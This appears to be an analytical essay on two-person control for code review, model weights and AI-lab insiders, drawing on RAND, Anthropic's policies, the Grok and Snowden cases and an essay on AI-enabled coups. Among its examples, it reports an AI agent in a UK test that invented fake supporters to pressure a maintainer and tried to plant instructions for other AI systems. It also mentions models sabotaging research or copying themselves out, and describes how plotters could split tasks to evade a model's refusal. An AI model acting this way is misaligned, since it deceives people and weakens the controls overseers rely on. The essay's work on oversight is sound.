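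Attackers can also use fake accounts to pressure someone into granting them real approval rights. XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems use, depended on one overworked volunteer. In 2022 several accounts, which researchers suspect were fake, complained about slow progress and urged him to share control. He gave a helpful contributor who called himself Jia Tan the right to approve changes. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that logins had become slightly slower.

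The maintainer's refusal in 2026 shows that human review can work even under deliberate pressure, though it is only one case. The maintainer could read the proposed change and had a stake in the project, unlike the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of its cases, because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

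### Whether an AI reviewer can be the second person

An AI reviewer cannot satisfy a two-person rule, which by definition requires two people, or Article 14(5), which specifies "natural persons". Where a rule requires only another approval, the software's configuration determines whether an AI system's approval counts.

As GitHub described its AI reviewer, Copilot, in 2025, it can comment on a proposed change, but its review neither counts toward the approvals a project requires nor blocks the change. GitHub also closed the gap that AWS had left open by preventing developers from giving the required approval for changes they ask Copilot's coding agent to write. Another person has to approve those changes.

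GitHub's automation service can give the second approval on a change if administrators allow it. GitHub added a setting to block this in 2022, because a developer could use a script to approve their own change. A platform also has little defence against an agent that works through a developer's account, since the platform records only the developer's name. Two agents using two colleagues' accounts could write and approve a change that neither colleague had read.

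An AI reviewer can't lose its job or reputation for approving malicious code, as a person can, so responsibility falls on the people who configured it or accepted its advice. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, makes the person who submits AI-assisted code fully responsible for it. Its documentation also bars AI agents from adding the line that certifies a contribution. An organisation that lets an AI reviewer approve changes could similarly name a person who answers for its approvals. That person should not be the author of the change, because the same person would then be answerable for both writing and approving it.

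An AI reviewer may still be better at detecting danger. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Using both kinds of reviewer also forces an attacker to deceive both. The agent in the UK test invented supporters to pressure the maintainer, and separately tried to plant instructions that other AI systems might follow. Social pressure should have little effect on a program that is given only the code, and instructions aimed at an AI system may look suspicious to a person. These are good reasons to require an AI reviewer's approval in addition to a named person's, but not in place of it.

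### Brandwine's objection

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that keeping a human in the loop is not the gold standard companies take it to be, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He thinks people soon stop paying attention. One reason is alarm fatigue. Another is the "normalization of deviance", Diane Vaughan's term from her study of the Challenger disaster, in which people get used to a risky practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with him.

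All four companies sell AI agents and would benefit if customers interrupted the agents less. Even so, the experiments on human approval support Brandwine, at least where people face a long series of prompts.

Amazon responded to its outages by adding more human review. This seems to contradict its security executive's position, but the two are compatible if reviews are rare enough for a colleague to read each change properly.

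However, reviews of AI-assisted changes may become common. If ten colleagues each submit two changes a day and a senior engineer spends 15 minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take five hours a day. If AI doubles the number of changes, they take ten hours, and the engineer has to rush them, delay them or pass some on. A company could avoid this by having the senior engineer review only changes that could do serious damage, and by having software block the most dangerous actions until a second person approves.

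AISI is also adding technical barriers. Its general security monitoring detected the agents' activity only after the fact, so it is tightening limits on internet access and introducing monitoring that can block forbidden actions as they happen. But somebody has to decide in advance what to forbid, and AISI had not anticipated that agents would use their internet access to target real people. The maintainer did not need to have anticipated this to see that the code was malicious.

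## Two-person control over laboratory staff and model weights

A maintainer who approves malicious code endangers one project and its users, while staff at an AI laboratory can copy or change the model, which may affect everyone who uses it. Four kinds of staff action are strong candidates for requiring a second person's approval.

| Action | What one person could do alone | What a second person would need to see |
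|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Take the whole model and run it elsewhere without safeguards | Where the copy is going, and why an existing copy won't do |
| Changing training data or standing instructions | Make the model favour somebody's interests, or plant a hidden flaw | The full change, and how the model behaves after it |
| Switching off monitoring | Hide whatever they or an AI agent do next | How long it will be off, and what will keep a record meanwhile |
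| Deploying a new model inside the company | Give an untested model access to the company's code and computers | Test results, and the permissions the model will have |

A company can reverse a bad instruction in minutes, but it can't recall stolen weights. Planted training data falls between the two, because the company can retrain the model only if somebody finds the flaw. Switching off monitoring can conceal all the other actions. Gaps in monitoring can also arise without malice. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance of unrestricted agents having unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

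### What the companies have published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. An employee who needs access to the model's weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and obtains a second person's authorisation. Access expires automatically after a limited time. An outsider who steals one employee's login therefore still needs a second person to authorise access.

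This is weaker than the nuclear two-person rule. The second person approves a period of access, and Anthropic does not describe anyone watching what the employee does during that time. An approver who reads only the stated reason also relies on the requester's account, like the bank checker who sees only the maker's entry.

Anthropic added a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, a control that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The weights are very large files, so the limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. In 2025 this limit was still preliminary.

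The company also requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to speed up re-review when an approved change gets a minor update. This saves effort, but edits made after approval are a known weak point, so well-designed payment systems cancel an approval after any edit. If Claude also wrote the code, its review may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

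OpenAI described a similar arrangement in June 2024, in which access to storage containing model weights needed approval from more than one party and the permission expired. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 instead ties security to levels defined by the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. None of these documents gives the number of requests that approvers refused or the results of any test with planted bad requests, so outsiders can't judge how well requiring a second approval works.

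### The insiders Anthropic left out

On 14 May 2025, shortly before the new controls took effect, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they were meant to meet. The standard, set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access.

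Under the two-party system, those people still needed a second person's approval, but Anthropic no longer promised that its controls would stop them. Before this change, which Anthropic called a "minor revision", the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from that promise.

The company argued in its policy's changelog that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft by one of the relatively few employees capable of it. This is a reasonable argument about probabilities, but a single thief could publish the weights and give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

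Critics objected that criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company can't promise to stop criminal groups if the promise excludes the employees whose accounts those groups would want. An incident in April 2026 lends this some support. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor. Using a model is less serious than holding its weights, but the group got in by the route the critics had in mind.

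Another objection concerned the cloud companies whose data centres run Claude. One critic calculated that the footnote's wording could cover two or three thousand people, many of them outside Anthropic, whereas most readers would have assumed 50 to 100. Anthropic staff replied publicly that the same protections applied in every data centre, and disputed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. One said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't know why the policy's wording was broader. He said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version.

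### The 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets a much higher aim for protection against insiders once AI can dramatically accelerate research. Developers should then be able to argue strongly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers.

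However, this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

To guard against insiders, Anthropic aims by 1 January 2027 to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. This could expose misconduct that two colleagues had agreed to hide. But searching records after a theft can't bring back a stolen copy of the model weights, so the plan can supplement a two-person rule but not replace it.

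In October 2026 the company also stopped routinely running an extra check on training, in which it reviewed samples of the data and rewards used to shape Claude's behaviour. The check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The existing reviews may have been good, or both checks may have missed the same problems. Planting a few bad examples would have helped to show which.

### RAND's five levels

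The best-known scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts and described what a company would need to resist increasingly capable attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Role of a second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None; the company restricts and logs access |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | None; the level does not cover insiders |
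| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At least two people approve updates to sensitive code, and several approve each full copy of the weights |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | As level 3, with limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | As level 4, with supervised physical access for everyone |

RAND requires a second person starting at level 3, the first level that covers insiders. The people who approve a full copy must include a senior executive, such as the head of information security. RAND adds that nobody should be able to bypass the approvals for security code, for example through a "force submit" command. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which involves someone outside the requester's team.

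RAND combines these approvals with limits on what even an authorised person can take. In one design, researchers may run any code on the weights but can each take out only one gigabyte of results a month. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to extract a model of 1,000 gigabytes, and fifty working together would need 20 months. RAND advises companies to assume that a copy a tenth of that size would be good enough, which fifty researchers could extract in two months. The limit weakens gradually as more people conspire, whereas a two-key rule can fail completely once two people do.

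Companies were only beginning to reach the security level that introduces two-person control. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* later put them at roughly level 3. Both estimates are informed guesses, because the companies don't publish enough for outsiders to check them.

### A draft standard for the highest level

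In March 2026 a task force of security specialists published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for level 5, based on NIST's catalogue. The draft directs companies to use dual authorisation above all for operations on their most capable models and on the cryptographic keys that protect them.

Any operation on the weights requires two people, at least one of whom must hold the highest of five clearance levels. Companies would enforce this rule with software that waits for several approvals, or by splitting a cryptographic key, as in Shamir's scheme. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the shielded areas where staff can access protected information. Anyone without the top clearance needs a continuous escort.

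The drafters want two-person control partly because they doubt that a private company can screen its staff well enough, and they ask whether governments will have to help. But if screening is unreliable, both people may have passed the same inadequate check.

The draft requires connections between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one manufacturer's flaw doesn't expose the data. But neither the guidance on dual authorisation nor NIST's catalogue has a similar requirement for the two approvers, who could share a team and a manager.

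Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models as possible insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves out. They expect many defences against spies to help, but this version contains no measures specific to that danger.

### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already required a review of such changes, but the person, whom xAI didn't name, had circumvented the review.

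It was the second such episode in three months. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

Both changes took only a few sentences of text and reached the public immediately. In the May case, one person could get around xAI's review rule, which shows why RAND insists on closing bypasses. The company promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, set up round-the-clock monitoring and publish the instructions. Publishing them lets people with no stake in xAI look for bad changes, although it doesn't reveal changes to the training data.

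In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic material after an update that was live for 16 hours. xAI apologised and blamed the update, but did not describe it as unauthorised. A mandatory second approval would have helped only if the approver had tested how Grok behaved and been willing to reject the update.

### The NSA after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has dealt with this problem for longer. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. Administrators can often read and copy almost anything on the machines they maintain, so one working alone could take material without a colleague noticing.

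That June, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that it would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. He later announced plans to cut their number by about 90%, mainly through automation. Having fewer administrators reduces both the number of people who could misuse such access and the number who need a partner.

The NSA announced a two-person rule, but in 2018 its inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access controls in its data centres and equipment rooms. This was despite the agency having a large budget, staff with government clearances and a very public reason to act. A company that has only recently adopted such a rule should therefore have somebody test whether staff follow it.

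Separate passwords would not have been enough either. According to a 2014 NSA memo to Congress, a colleague typed his own password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and Snowden captured it. Snowden denied tricking colleagues or stealing passwords. Physical security keys like Anthropic's make this kind of theft much harder if nobody lends one out.

### Colleagues with the same shares and the same boss

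Two employees of an AI company usually have much in common besides their employer. They may both own its shares, work to the same launch deadline and report to the same manager.

Two employees who both hold equity in the company could be a good check on copying model weights but a poor one on deployment. Theft of the weights could reduce the company's value, so both have a financial reason to prevent it. But both may lose money if they refuse to deploy a model on time.

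Anthropic recognises the problem when it selects outside reviewers for its risk reports. Its 2026 policy bars the individuals who conduct a review from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Hardly any employee who approves a colleague's request could meet that standard.

Shared beliefs may matter as much as money. Anthropic argues in the policy that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones continued. Two approvers who both accept this will tend to accept the same risks, even if neither owns shares in the company. As a partial remedy, the policy requires the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to also approve the risk report when a major reason for proceeding is that competitors would create the risk anyway. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, though they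 may share its beliefs.

In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on a risk report. This formally requires two approvals, but they are less independent if the chief executive influences the officer's pay or can replace the officer, as chief executives normally can with senior staff.

Even a board can find it hard to refuse an executive when nearly everyone else has reasons to side with the executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, while a sale of employees' shares at a high valuation was in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The employees may have sincerely thought the board was wrong, and the board had explained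 its decision poorly.

An executive who can't persuade the key holders may be able to replace them, or tell an administrator to edit the list of approvers. A company can make this harder by requiring two keys to change that list and giving one of them to someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

### Friction and a shortage of approvers

Thiergart argues that some government methods would not work for AI companies because official clearances take too long, many technical staff are not US citizens, and dividing information into strict compartments would slow research too much. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

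A small group makes it harder for a thief to find a partner. Suppose each colleague has an independent 1% chance of being willing to help, and the thief can safely ask all of them. The chance that at least one would agree is 17% with 19 colleagues and 63% with 99. If software picks the approver at random and the thief gets only one attempt, the chance is 1% for either group. Random selection helps more than shrinking the group, but it works only if enough qualified people are available at any hour.

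If the approver is slow to answer, staff will look for ways around the rule. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its remaining tasks. A laboratory can reduce the burden by requiring approval for fewer actions. RAND's restricted interfaces let researchers use a model for many purposes without being able to copy it, so a second person has to judge only unusual requests.

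Stopping something dangerous should also require only one person. An engineer who sees model weights being transferred out of the laboratory at night should be able to cut the connection alone, and a second person can help decide when to restore it. Similarly, in the missile force, the crew of a single launch capsule can cancel a launch that they cannot start alone.

### When a seizure of power needs fewer people

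All these controls assume that a wrongdoer needs other people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could weaken this assumption for whole countries. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has traditionally needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might be able to seize power with almost no help from others.

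They described three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Somebody could secretly build loyalties into AI systems that others, perhaps including the military, then adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or develop weapons.

Requiring a second person to approve changes to training data is especially important because one engineer could otherwise give a model a secret loyalty. The loyalty could last for years if that model helped train its successors and passed it on. The three researchers recommended audits for such loyalties, rules against helping with coups, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions.

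The argument is a forecast, and no coup of this kind has happened. It assumes that AI systems can replace most of the people a government relies on, and that rival companies and states fail to respond in time. However, a company can't easily add independent controls after a small group has taken charge of its AI systems.

Another possible check appears in the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave and is used in its training. Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The model's cooperation would in effect be a second approval that the company could not give on its behalf.

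Copies of a model differ from soldiers because they all have the same training. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about one in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one model replace those people and all decide alike, with a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 99%. Training could also make it almost certain that every copy would refuse. Real soldiers are not fully independent, since they share orders, loyalties and fears.

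Plotters could also avoid a refusal by hiding their purpose, for example by dividing the plan into harmless-looking tasks, as attackers do with other AI agents, so that no copy of the model has enough information to refuse. A model that refused whenever it was uncertain would block a lot of legitimate work for governments and companies.

The most serious weakness is that the owners control the training. Under the constitution, Claude may decline to take part but should not undermine legitimate human oversight, including retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since a model with mistaken values should not be able to prevent its own correction. But if the plotters control retraining, they could try to train the refusal away. They could also use a different model, since the constitution covers general-use Claude models but not every specialised one.

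The model's refusal is therefore only as secure as the human controls on its training and deployment. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. If two independent parties had to approve those weights, the check could expose somebody who secretly substituted a more obedient model. It would not detect a loyalty already trained into the approved weights, so the company would still need to require a second person's approval for changes to the training data.
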